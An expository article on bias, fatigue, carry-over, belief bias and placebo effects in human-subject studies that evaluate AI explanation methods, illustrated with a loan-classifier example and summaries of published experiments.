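# Bias, Fatigue and Carry-over in Human-Subject Studies of AI Explanations

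## What a human-subject study of explanations measures

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. It mainly develops explanation methods, which are procedures for explaining why a model gave an output, for example with highlighted words, a heatmap or a written reason. The direct way to find out whether these explanations help people is a human-subject study, an experiment in which participants use, rate or compare explanations.

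Most papers on explainable AI do not include a human-subject study. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested their explanations on people. That figure is probably too low, because the search only caught papers whose title or abstract mentioned a user test. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five did such a test.

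Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loan applications. Each application lists income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. The explanation method highlights the features that most influenced the output, so a refused application might have the debt and job tenure marked in yellow. A participant recruited online sees twenty or so applications and forms a mental model, an idea of how the classifier behaves, perhaps that it refuses anyone who owes more than half a year's income. The researchers want to know whether the highlighting made her mental model more accurate. They have to judge this from her answers to their questions, because they cannot observe the mental model directly.

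### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels by how much of the real situation they keep. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. The bank's own loan officers would work through applications with and without the highlighting, and the researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also set a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by another person help with the same task. Application-grounded evaluations provide strong evidence, but it is hard to get. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. One of the medical studies among them had fourteen professionals, and another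 had five radiologists.

A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task but keeps its essence. For example, lay people might predict what the loan model will output, which costs less, allows bigger samples and lets the researchers control difficulty and time pressure. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features the method highlights. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model in question, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

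Their rule is that the claim should match the evaluation. If a paper claims that highlighting helps loan officers spot discrimination, a count of highlighted features does not support it. How well results at one level predict results at another needs to be tested. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for one functional measure in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They generated synthetic curves, simulated a classifier whose rule they knew, and shifted a heatmap so that it overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that decided the class. People predicted the classifier's outputs less well at 70% than at 100%, but not noticeably worse at 55% than at 70%, so a better functional score did not always mean better human understanding.

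### What participants answer

The simplest measure is a rating. After twenty loan decisions, the participant marks from one to five how far she agrees that the highlighting helped her understand the model. This is a fair record of her impression, which matters if the question is whether people will accept the explanation. But Rong and colleagues note that the understanding people report often differs from the understanding they demonstrate. Ratings also reflect factors unrelated to the explanation. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, had online workers rate how easy various sets of if-then rules were to use. The ratings largely followed how long the questions took, and the researchers pointed out that finishing sooner also meant a higher rate of pay.

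In a binary forced choice, the participant sees a pair of explanations, such as two ways of highlighting the same refused application, and picks the better one. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this as a quantitative test of face validity, because it measures the percentage of choices in which an explanation looks more sensible than the alternative. That percentage depends on the alternative, and being preferred to a poor one proves very little. Suh and colleagues found that many of the human evaluations they read either asked a yes-or-no question about whether a method was explainable or compared it with a baseline that had grammatical errors or faulty logic.

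Forward simulation gives participants a task with right answers instead of asking for their opinions. The participant sees an application and its highlighting, with the output hidden, and predicts whether the model will approve or refuse it. In Baer and colleagues' study, each person predicted a classifier's labels for curves, 20 times with feedback as training and then 20 times without. The score was the share of the last 20 predictions that matched the classifier. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50%. The explanation must not reveal the output. Their heatmap marked where to look, and the participant had to work out whether the curve had a peak or a valley there. A loan explanation that coloured debt red for "counts towards refusal" could fail this condition, because a participant could infer the output from the colour.

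In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone with excellent judgement about who repays loans may therefore score badly on a poor model. A high score shows that a participant can predict the output, which doesn't require fully understanding the model. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 people got at least 16 of 20 answers right with fully correct heatmaps, but only 12 of them could state the rule.

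In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the application, the highlighting and the output, say a refusal, and then predicts the output for the same applicant with half the debt. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of explanations for language models, defines the task this way. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term for a related task, in which the participant names a change that would turn the refusal into an approval, so results reported under the same term are not always comparable. Both versions test whether the participant knows which features matter and in which direction, which is close to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

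The task is harder than forward simulation (Lage and colleagues' participants were less accurate on it). If most changes leave the output alone, a participant who always answers "no change" scores well without understanding anything, which is a good reason to balance the answers, as Lage and colleagues did. It is also best to score an explanation by how much it improves predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did this with a language model in place of the participant, comparing the model's predictions from a transcript plus an explanation with its predictions from the transcript alone.

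Researchers can also give participants a defective model and see whether they notice. For example, the loan model might depend heavily on postcode, and the highlighting might reveal this. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people tried to identify defective models using feature highlighting, but relied mainly on the models' predictions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Although this is a rating, it has a defensible right answer if the classifier relies on a spurious cue. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about such cues. This was a sensible precaution, because people who know there is something to find will search differently.

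*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) gave participants the narrower task of choosing, from six options, the range of a feature where a model of bicycle demand makes substantial errors. The study scored this separately from their understanding of the model's logic and the accuracy of their own forecasts, which makes sense because a person can understand a model's logic and still not see where it fails. If participants find the flaw, that is good evidence that the explanation exposes it, but much weaker evidence that it exposes others.

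### Who sees which condition

Researchers usually compare answers across conditions, such as highlighting method A, highlighting method B and no explanation. In a between-participant design, researchers randomly assign each person to one condition. In a within-participant design, each person takes part in every condition. In Rong and colleagues' survey, slightly more than 55% of the studies were between-participant, around 30% were within-participant and about 15% were a mixture. *CoAX* (2026), a forward-simulation study with 335 participants, mixed the two designs. Each person saw only one type of explanation, to avoid learning effects, but answered test questions both with and without it.

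A within-participant design is attractive because it compares people with themselves. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, illustrates this with six sports-card dealers, each of whom quoted a price to a man and to a woman. Women were quoted $10 more on average when both quotes are used, but the gap appears to be only $1.67 when the analysis uses just the first quote from each dealer, as in a between-participant design. Some dealers quoted higher prices than others, and with only three dealers in each group, those differences hid most of the gap.

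The drawback is that participants give their second answer after already completing the first condition. By then, according to KPU Pressbooks' *Experimental Design*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook, they may have had practice, become tired or bored, started to interpret the task differently, or guessed what the researchers hope to find.

### One response as a sum

Say the loan participant is in the second half of a within-participant study. She used method A on twenty applications, has moved on to method B, and now gets 14 of 20 predictions right. That 14 can stand for a sum:

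$$Y_{ij} = a_i + b_m + q_{im} + p_j + c_{m'} + e_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the participant, $j$ the part of the session, $m$ the method she is using and $m'$ the method she used just before. With invented numbers:

| Term | In the loan study | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, $a_i$ | How well she does with no help, guesses included | 11 |
| Benefit, $b_m$ | What method B's highlighting adds | +2 |
| Prior belief, $q_{im}$ | Her own view that banks refuse people in debt, which happens to fit this model | +1 |
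| Period effect, $p_j$ | Practice, less any tiredness, by the second half | +1 |
| Carry-over, $c_{m'}$ | What she still remembers from method A | +1 |
| Noise, $e_{ij}$ | Lucky and unlucky guesses | −2 |

The researchers want the 2 and see only the 14.

Statisticians use nearly the same model for drug trials in which patients switch treatments. *Switching Design for Assessment of Interchangeability in Biosimilar Studies* models a response as an overall mean plus effects of the subject, the period, the current drug and the previous drug, plus random error. Studies of explanations also need a term for prior belief.

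The sum is a simplification because it adds the same benefit for every participant. In Baer and colleagues' study, some participants who saw fully correct heatmaps had high accuracy, while others were near chance. The sum also has no upper limit, but a participant who already scores close to 20 out of 20 can gain few more points. If the response is a rating, the benefit term mixes what participants learned from the explanation with how convincing they found it.

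To compare A with B, researchers subtract one average from the other. In a within-participant design, differences in ability cancel because each person contributes to both averages. The effects of belief, period and carry-over may not cancel. List states the extra conditions such a design needs: everybody stays to the end, responses do not drift with time (he calls this temporal stability), and earlier treatments do not affect later answers (causal transience). In a between-participant design, each person gets only one condition, so there is no carry-over and everybody answers in the same period. Differences in ability remain, but random assignment spreads them evenly across the groups on average, so they behave like noise.

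### Why more participants do not remove a bias

Noise moves individual scores up and down at random, while a bias shifts the result in one direction. The difference matters most when a researcher responds to a doubtful result by recruiting more people, because a larger sample averages out noise but does not remove bias.

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, each worth two points. Every participant uses A first and B second, practice adds one point in the second half, and nothing carries over. The true difference between the methods is 0, but B will score 1 point higher on average. If the B-minus-A differences vary between participants with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the average difference is $4/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ participants. This is the average's typical distance from its expected value of 1.

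| Participants | Standard error | Typical 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

With 16 people the interval still includes the true value, but with 100 it does not. With 1,600 the researchers would report a precise but false advantage for B. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* simulates the same problem in medical data. With no real effect but a weak hidden bias, larger samples narrowed the interval around a wrong value. Pooling several studies that share the flaw does not help either, as *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?* points out. In the loan study, a crossover in which half of the participants start on B would cancel the practice point.

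A bias of the same size in both conditions does not change the difference between them. If common sense about debt adds three points whichever method the participant uses, both averages rise by three and the difference stays at 0, though the raised scores would still not prove that people understood the model. A bias that differs between conditions distorts the comparison. If method B highlights the features people already suspect, common sense might add three points under B and only one under A. B would then lead by two points even though its participants understood the model no better, and adding participants would only make that lead look more certain.

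Random assignment and a large enough sample can deal with ability and noise. The next sections cover prior belief, the persuasive part of the benefit term, the period effect and carry-over, and then the designs and tasks that keep these terms out of the comparison.

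## Participants who answer from their own beliefs

Belief bias is the tendency to judge or predict from what one already believes instead of from the evidence shown. Psychologists study it with syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, give two examples from the psychological literature. The first is "All birds are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore, no birds can fly." The second replaces birds with cats. Both are valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but people call the bird syllogism invalid more often because they know that birds fly.

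Forward simulation also asks people to set their own beliefs aside, but a participant can do well without doing so if the model is usually right. Take the loan classifier again, and count an output as right when it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Say the model is right on a share $m$ of applications. The participant ignores the highlighting, judges each applicant herself, and is right on a share $k$. With two possible outputs, she matches the model whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, this happens with probability

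$$P(\text{match}) = km + (1-k)(1-m)$$

A participant asked to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions may give her own answers instead. If she and the model are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, she scores 82% while knowing nothing about the model. If the model is right only 20% of the time, she scores 26%.

Correct answers that come from participants' own beliefs also hide differences between explanation methods. Suppose method A lets people work out the model's output on 60% of applications and method B on 40%, and they use their own judgement for the rest. If that judgement matches the model on a share $f$ of applications, the totals are $0.6 + 0.4f$ and $0.4 + 0.6f$, so A leads by $0.2(1-f)$. With the good model ($f = 0.82$), the lead is under 4 points, which a study could easily miss. With the bad one ($f = 0.26$), it is about 15 points.

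### A strong model and a weak one

González and colleagues looked for this effect with reading-comprehension models, which answer a question by marking a span of words in a passage. Their models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is very small by current standards. The strong model had learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and it got about 75% of the study's questions right. The weak model had learned to mark the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared, and it got about 15% right. For example, one question about the Latin form of the word "Norman" ended in "first recorded", so the weak model would mark "recorded" when the right answer was the 9th century. Each model answered questions about ordinary passages and adversarial ones, which contained a distractor sentence of a kind that fools such models but not people.

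The study compared two explanation methods, both of which highlight influential words. Plain gradients score a word by how sharply the model's output changes when the word's numerical representation changes slightly. Integrated gradients add up such gradients along a path from an uninformative reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$. The score for feature $i$ is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

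where $F$ is the model's output. The extra work corrects a known fault of plain gradients, which can give no weight to a feature that matters. A baseline group saw no highlighting.

The 123 participants were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each took part in only one condition and answered 35 questions, for about 4,300 responses in all. For each question, they marked the words they expected the model to choose and then saw the model's answer. The table gives the share of participants' answers that matched the model's, with the share that matched the correct answer in brackets. It leaves out each person's first 15 answers.

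| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, ordinary | 0.45 (0.46) | 0.84 (0.88) | 0.79 (0.81) |
| Strong, adversarial | 0.38 (0.48) | 0.52 (0.35) | 0.49 (0.60) |
| Weak, ordinary | 0.16 (0.48) | 0.58 (0.22) | 0.69 (0.06) |
| Weak, adversarial | 0.12 (0.34) | 0.63 (0.18) | 0.72 (0.15) |

The baseline column shows belief bias most clearly. On ordinary passages, people without highlighting gave the true answer about equally often for both models (0.46 and 0.48), but they scored 29 points higher on the strong model because it was right more often. With the weak model, they gave the true answer three times as often as the model's answer, even though after every question they saw the model's choice.

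Highlighting helped in almost every condition, but the better method depended on the model. A researcher who used only the usual set-up, the strong model on ordinary passages, would have recommended integrated gradients (0.84 against 0.79 for plain gradients). With the weak model, plain gradients did better (0.69 against 0.58), a statistically significant difference.

The likely reason is that a strong model's highlighting falls on the same words participants already believe are the answer. A participant who finds the highlighting confusing can still pick out the answer she expected among the highlighted words. With the weak model, she has only the highlighting to go on. Participants shown integrated gradients still chose the true answer 22% of the time, against 6% with plain gradients, and González and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients highlighted words participants found irrelevant.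 Some of the benefit of both methods may also have come from participants copying the model's answer, since the highlighting could include it and the weak model's answer was a single word.

### How solid the reversal is

Integrated gradients' 5-point lead with the strong model could easily be due to chance. If the 123 people were spread evenly over the twelve conditions, each condition had about ten people and, after the cut, about 200 answers. The standard error of a difference between two such conditions is roughly 4 points, and it would be larger after accounting for the similarity between answers from the same person.

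The lead also depends on leaving out the first 15 answers. González and colleagues treated these as training because accuracy rose at around the fifteenth question in both explanation groups, while the baseline group stayed level or got slightly worse. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do once they have learned to read the highlighting, but the researchers chose the cut after looking at the data, and it favours integrated gradients, which participants took longer to learn. Over all 35 answers, plain gradients led on ordinary passages with both models, by 0.82 to 0.71 with the strong one and 0.64 to 0.34 with the weak one, so the ranking does not reverse in the full data.

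The effect of changing the model appears both after the cut and in the full data. Going from the strong model to the weak one took plain gradients from 5 points behind to 11 ahead after the cut, a shift of 16 points, and from 11 ahead to 30 ahead in the full data, a shift of 19. The full data look much like the loan calculation, in which falling back on belief shrinks a real difference without reversing it. This shift is better evidence for the role of belief than the reversal is.

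### Choosing the better of two models

In a second experiment, González and colleagues showed 48 people the highlighting from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better in practice. Each person judged 30 examples. When comparing the strong model with the last-word model, people chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

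The researchers then replaced the last-word model with a medium one, a smaller version of BERT that scored about 20 points below the strong model on a standard accuracy measure. People using plain gradients still chose correctly 85% of the time. With integrated gradients, the share of correct choices fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. In this comparison, half of the comments on integrated gradients were complaints about irrelevant words in the question, compared with about 15% for plain gradients.

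Participants should use their own beliefs in this task, because knowing the right answer lets them see when a model has highlighted the wrong words. But almost any highlighting would expose the last-word model in the easy pair, so a score of 95% is weak evidence that a method could separate two models a company might realistically choose between. The participants were all crowd workers, and González and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer might find integrated gradients more useful.

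### Instructions and time pressure

Telling participants to predict the model's answer and disregard the right one may not be enough to stop them from answering from their own beliefs. González and colleagues gave this instruction, but participants who saw no highlighting still gave the true answer about half the time on ordinary passages.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers the same instruction in a counterfactual simulation. The volunteers saw how GPT-4, a model from 2023, had answered a yes-or-no question, and predicted its answer to an altered version. They were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanation and 63.4% with it. Accuracy varied far more with the type of alteration. Without explanations, it ranged from 36% when the new question overturned a background assumption to 82% when it swapped a word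 like "all" for "some". Some participants expected the model to repeat its first answer, which is a different shortcut from giving their own opinion. Hong and Roth did not count how often people gave their own opinion, so the small gain from explanations cannot be attributed to belief bias alone.

Participants probably rely more on their own beliefs when they hurry. González and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people did so when they had to answer quickly, and crowd workers have a financial reason to hurry. González and colleagues also cite evidence that people examine threatening or offensive arguments more carefully than neutral ones, and most passages in studies of explanations are neutral. Their own experiment did not vary the time available. With the weak model on ordinary passages, people took 17 seconds a question with integrated gradients and 33 with plain gradients,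 and the slower group was more accurate. But the two groups saw different highlighting, which could explain both differences.

Paying participants for accuracy might slow them down, and so might making them commit to their own answer first. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people with AI advice made the best decisions when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. In a simulation study, that first answer would also give researchers a direct record of each participant's belief. The risk is that people stick to their first answer.

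### Controls and their costs

The easiest control is to score every answer twice, against the model's output and against the truth. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does this in a test of explanations for bird classifiers. Double scoring reveals belief bias but does not remove it, and the two scores are the same wherever the model is right. Researchers therefore need questions on which the model is wrong. They can select more of its errors for the test, or change the model, the inputs or the subject matter.

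A deliberately weak model makes plenty of errors. The objection is that nobody would deploy a model that answers with the last word of the question, so an explanation method that does well on it might do badly on a model in real use. González and colleagues' data allow a partial check. In their most realistic comparison, between the strong and medium models, plain gradients did clearly better, as they had with the weak model. On ordinary passages with the strong model, which seems the more relevant test, integrated gradients did better after the cut. The strong model on adversarial passages is another realistic case, but the result is inconclusive because integrated gradients led by 3 points after the cut and plain gradients led by 11 in the full data.

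The objection is weaker than it looks, but one study with about a dozen people in each condition can't rule it out. A one-word rule may also suit some methods better than others. A more convincing weak model would have a fault that real models have. For example, a loan classifier that relies heavily on postcode would contradict most people's expectations about lending, but a bank might build one like it by accident.

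Distractor inputs avoid the objection because the model under test stays the same, but they work only some of the time. The strong model's accuracy measure fell from 0.79 to 0.66 on the adversarial passages, so participants could still predict many of its answers from their own beliefs. The task also became much harder. With integrated gradients, participants' accuracy dropped from 0.84 to 0.52, which makes it less clear whether their errors came from a poor explanation or a difficult question.

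Another option is to hide what the outputs mean, for example by calling the professions in a text-classification task "Class 1" and "Class 2". Participants then cannot answer from general knowledge until they have worked out which label is which. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a flaw in this control when they used language models as participants. They built a worthless explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0, and it beat every genuine method they compared it with because it revealed the hidden label. A human participant could use the same clue. Replacing the words in the explanation with codes would not fully solve the problem, since synonyms and descriptions can also reveal the label.

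Researchers can use a fictional domain so that participants have no prior knowledge to answer from. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told people that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and recommended meals or medicines for them. Each question was about a different alien with its own rules, and a dictionary listed which foods or drugs belonged to each category. The researchers recruited 600 people and excluded those who failed practice questions, leaving 452. Results were similar for both stories, with each extra line of explanation adding about 3.8 seconds to a response about recipes and 3.3 seconds to one about medicine. This suggests that the choice of story had little effect on how people processed the rules.

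In the verification task, participants saw the output and checked whether it followed from the rules. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, which gave them close control over length and wording, but the study did not test an explanation method on a real model. The fictional domain also excluded prior beliefs that matter in practice. An experienced loan officer, for example, has firm views about who repays, and an experiment with aliens cannot show whether an explanation would change her mind about what the model does.

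A compromise is to use real topics on which people have only weak expectations. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, chose road deaths by country, quality of living by city, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. They expected people to understand a rule in these domains without being able to judge reliably whether it was correct. Expectations still seemed to influence the answers about cities, where participants found a rule more plausible if it contained a condition that other crowd workers had rated as relevant to quality of living. The researchers found no such relation for road deaths.

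### Other biases in reading rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied rule-based models, which consist of if-then statements such as "if the veil is white and the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous". People can read such rules directly, and researchers also use them to explain less transparent models. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) list twenty biases that could distort how people read these rules. They took the biases from psychology and state that most still need testing on machine learning.

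Fürnkranz and colleagues tested a few of these biases in experiments with 390 people and 2,958 judgments. In the main task, participants saw a long and a short rule that covered similar numbers of cases and said which was more plausible. The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. People preferred longer rules about mushrooms (0.37) and cities (0.20), but showed no length preference for rules about road deaths or films.

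People may have preferred longer rules partly because they misread "and". Someone who takes "white veil and foul odour" to cover mushrooms with either property will think that each added condition makes the rule apply more widely. When the researchers added screening questions that required reading "and" correctly, the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms (0.28), so misreading can be only part of the explanation.

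Fürnkranz and colleagues also found that people neglect sample size. They showed participants pairs of film rules, along with how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. Participants favoured the rule with the higher success rate (0.24) but did not noticeably consider the number of films, although a rate based on 995 films is much more reliable than one based on 55. A test of the recognition heuristic, the habit of rating familiar things more highly, found no significant effect. The test used links between Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for familiarity, so it may have missed a real effect.

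For most of the other biases, the review infers the effects from psychology. Confirmation bias would lead an analyst to pick out the rules that support her existing hypothesis, which is close to belief bias. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment on a related bias in which instructions to look for evidence on both sides cut its incidence from 50% to 27.5%. Such instructions would be easy to add to a study of explanations, but the experiment did not involve explanations. Negativity bias would draw more attention to a rule that predicts something bad, such as a refused loan. Some work directly addresses anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first information received. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, cites a study by Nourani and colleagues of how anchoring affects the mental models people form.

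Some of the inferred biases would have opposite effects. Suppose a loan rule refuses applicants with high debt, and a second version adds a condition that barely matters, such as a recent change of address. Information bias, the tendency to want more information even when it is useless, would make the longer version more attractive. The weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe it less, would make the longer version less attractive. Researchers cannot tell from psychology alone which effect would be stronger, so they would have to show people both versions of the rule.

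## Explanations that convince without informing

Suppose the researchers in the loan study highlighted randomly chosen features in yellow instead. The participant might still trust the classifier more, feel that she understood it better and honestly rate the highlighting four out of five, even though she had learned nothing about the model.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. Leaving out minor features to make an explanation easier to follow counts as persuasion in this sense, so a persuasive explanation need not be dishonest. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates plausibility (whether people find an explanation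 coherent and understandable), utility (whether it helps them reach a goal) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model works). Participants' ratings of explanations mostly measure plausibility.

Participants can give higher ratings without having learned anything, because they like getting a reason, because following an explanation feels like understanding the model, or because the explanation agrees with what they already think.

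### The effect of having any explanation

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. In a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of a system that recommended healthy choices, placebo explanations raised trust in the system as much as real ones did.

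A study with a placebo control has three groups, which see no explanation, a placebo explanation and a real explanation. Suppose people score $a$ on average without an explanation, seeing anything that looks like an explanation adds $s$, and the information in a real explanation adds $d$. The groups then average $a$, $a+s$ and $a+s+d$. Subtracting the placebo group's average from the real group's leaves $d$, the part the researchers care about. Comparing the real explanation with no explanation gives $s+d$, which could be large even if the explanation contains no information.

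Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran such a study with 189 people in three groups of 63. Participants chose the ages at which hypothetical people should claim their US Social Security pensions, and a public benefits calculator supplied the right answers. They practised on ten cases and then took a ten-case test without help, with a bonus for accuracy. During practice, the placebo group was told, for example, that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits. The third group read what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that the person would live long and should therefore file late to get higher monthly payments.

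In the test, people who had read actionable explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, significantly less than the placebo group's 3.05. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. The researchers tested this with an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, here half a point on a seven-point scale. The ratings only just met the criterion for equivalence ($p = 0.048$). For satisfaction with the practice section and the perceived power of the explanations, the researchers found neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

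People given placebo explanations were also not significantly more satisfied than people given none on the only rating that all three groups gave, which was for the practice section. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ratings can miss a real difference in quality more strongly than the claim that empty explanations earn good ratings. Because it used a calculator with fixed rules and explanations that the researchers wrote, it provides little evidence about how people respond to explanations of a learned model.

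Ratings did correlate somewhat with performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and thought the explanations more powerful (−0.32). But participants saw their error and bonus after each test answer and gave their ratings at the end, so those who did well may have given higher ratings simply because they knew they had done well.

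### What a placebo control leaves open

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a placebo in a larger experiment, with 796 crowd workers. Each worker saw ten pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made the second less accurate. The workers saw bar charts of the features that most affected each model's predictions and chose the model they thought would be more accurate.

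The real charts came from ridge, lasso or SHAP. Ridge and lasso are simple linear models whose weights serve as the explanation, and SHAP divides a model's prediction among its features. The placebo charts showed random weights. All the charts looked alike, so workers could not tell which method they had. Each worker saw only one method, applied to either a dense dataset of 19 numerical features or a sparse one with eight more features. The table gives the share of correct choices.

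| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Workers given random weights as a placebo should have chosen correctly 50% of the time, but they reached 60.2% on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers picked the model with the lower displayed error, despite instructions not to. That strategy gives the right answer for five of the ten dense pairs and six of the ten sparse ones, which fits the placebo scores almost exactly.

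On the sparse data, lasso scored a little above the 50% guessing rate but 6 points below the placebo of random weights. SHAP's lead was almost 20 points over guessing and 9 over the placebo. If the workers were spread evenly, each cell holds about 1,000 answers, and a difference between two cells has a standard error of a little over 2 points, before allowing for repeated answers from the same person. SHAP's lead over the placebo on the sparse data is much larger than that error, while the leads of 3 to 6 points on the dense data are less secure.

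However, random weights can mislead workers. A worker who believes a chart that falsely gives most of the weight to the number of reviews may do worse than with no chart. The difference between the real explanation and the placebo would then overstate how much workers learned from the real one. Shymanski and colleagues regard random or false explanations as generally unsuitable baselines for placebo studies, and their own placebos only restated known facts. Even so, their placebo group had a slightly larger error than the group with no explanation (3.05 against 2.87 years). The actionable group earned higher bonuses than both groups, but its error was significantly smaller only than the placebo group's. A study with a placebo therefore still needs a group without explanations, which Dinu and colleagues did not have.

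Subtracting the placebo's score from the real explanation's also assumes that the two are equally convincing. Participants may rate the placebo lower because they notice that it is empty, so researchers should ask them afterwards whether they thought it was genuine. This problem is worse with text, where a restatement is easy to spot, than with heatmaps. Colin and colleagues used an uninformative heatmap as a control. A real explanation can also get a higher rating than a placebo because it better matches people's expectations, so a study needs a task with right answers to show that participants learned about the model.

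### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Participants lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices and natural phenomena after trying to explain them. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts or procedures. One suggested reason is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together.

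Explanations that list features may encourage this mistake. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested the idea with a model that predicted from seven features whether a borrower would default. Participants played private lenders and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. Red cells had raised the predicted risk and blue cells had lowered it, by amounts that SHAP had calculated. For each applicant $x$, the amounts $\phi_i$ add up to the difference between the predicted risk $f(x)$ and the average of 32%:

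$$f(x) = 0.32 + \sum_{i=1}^{7} \phi_i(x)$$

The sum is exact for the applicant on the screen, but $\phi_i$ depends on all of that applicant's features. Having three children might lower the risk by 7 points for one person and by a different amount for another, so a participant who remembers "children lower the risk" has a rule the model does not follow.

In a study by Chromik and colleagues, 40 people took part with a moderator on a video call and 107 crowd workers took part alone. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 included knowing how feature values interact.

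| After the participant had ... | Moderated | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| seen predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| written down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicted the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seen her results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. They had learned something, but less than they thought: on average, they answered 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight prediction questions correctly, respectively, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

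Writing an explanation was enough to lower the moderated group's ratings, as in the original psychology experiments. The crowd workers barely changed theirs until they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues think the crowd workers made less effort, which fits the time they spent exploring the explanations: 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group. But the moderated participants came from a university mailing list, so the moderator may not account for the whole difference.

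The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is weaker evidence that the explanations caused a feeling of understanding, because all the crowd workers saw the model without explanations first, and a few more minutes with it might have raised their ratings anyway. The final fall is also hard to interpret, because a poor test score can be disappointing as well as informative. A group that gave the same series of ratings without taking a test would have helped with both problems.

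### Practitioners with ready-made explanations

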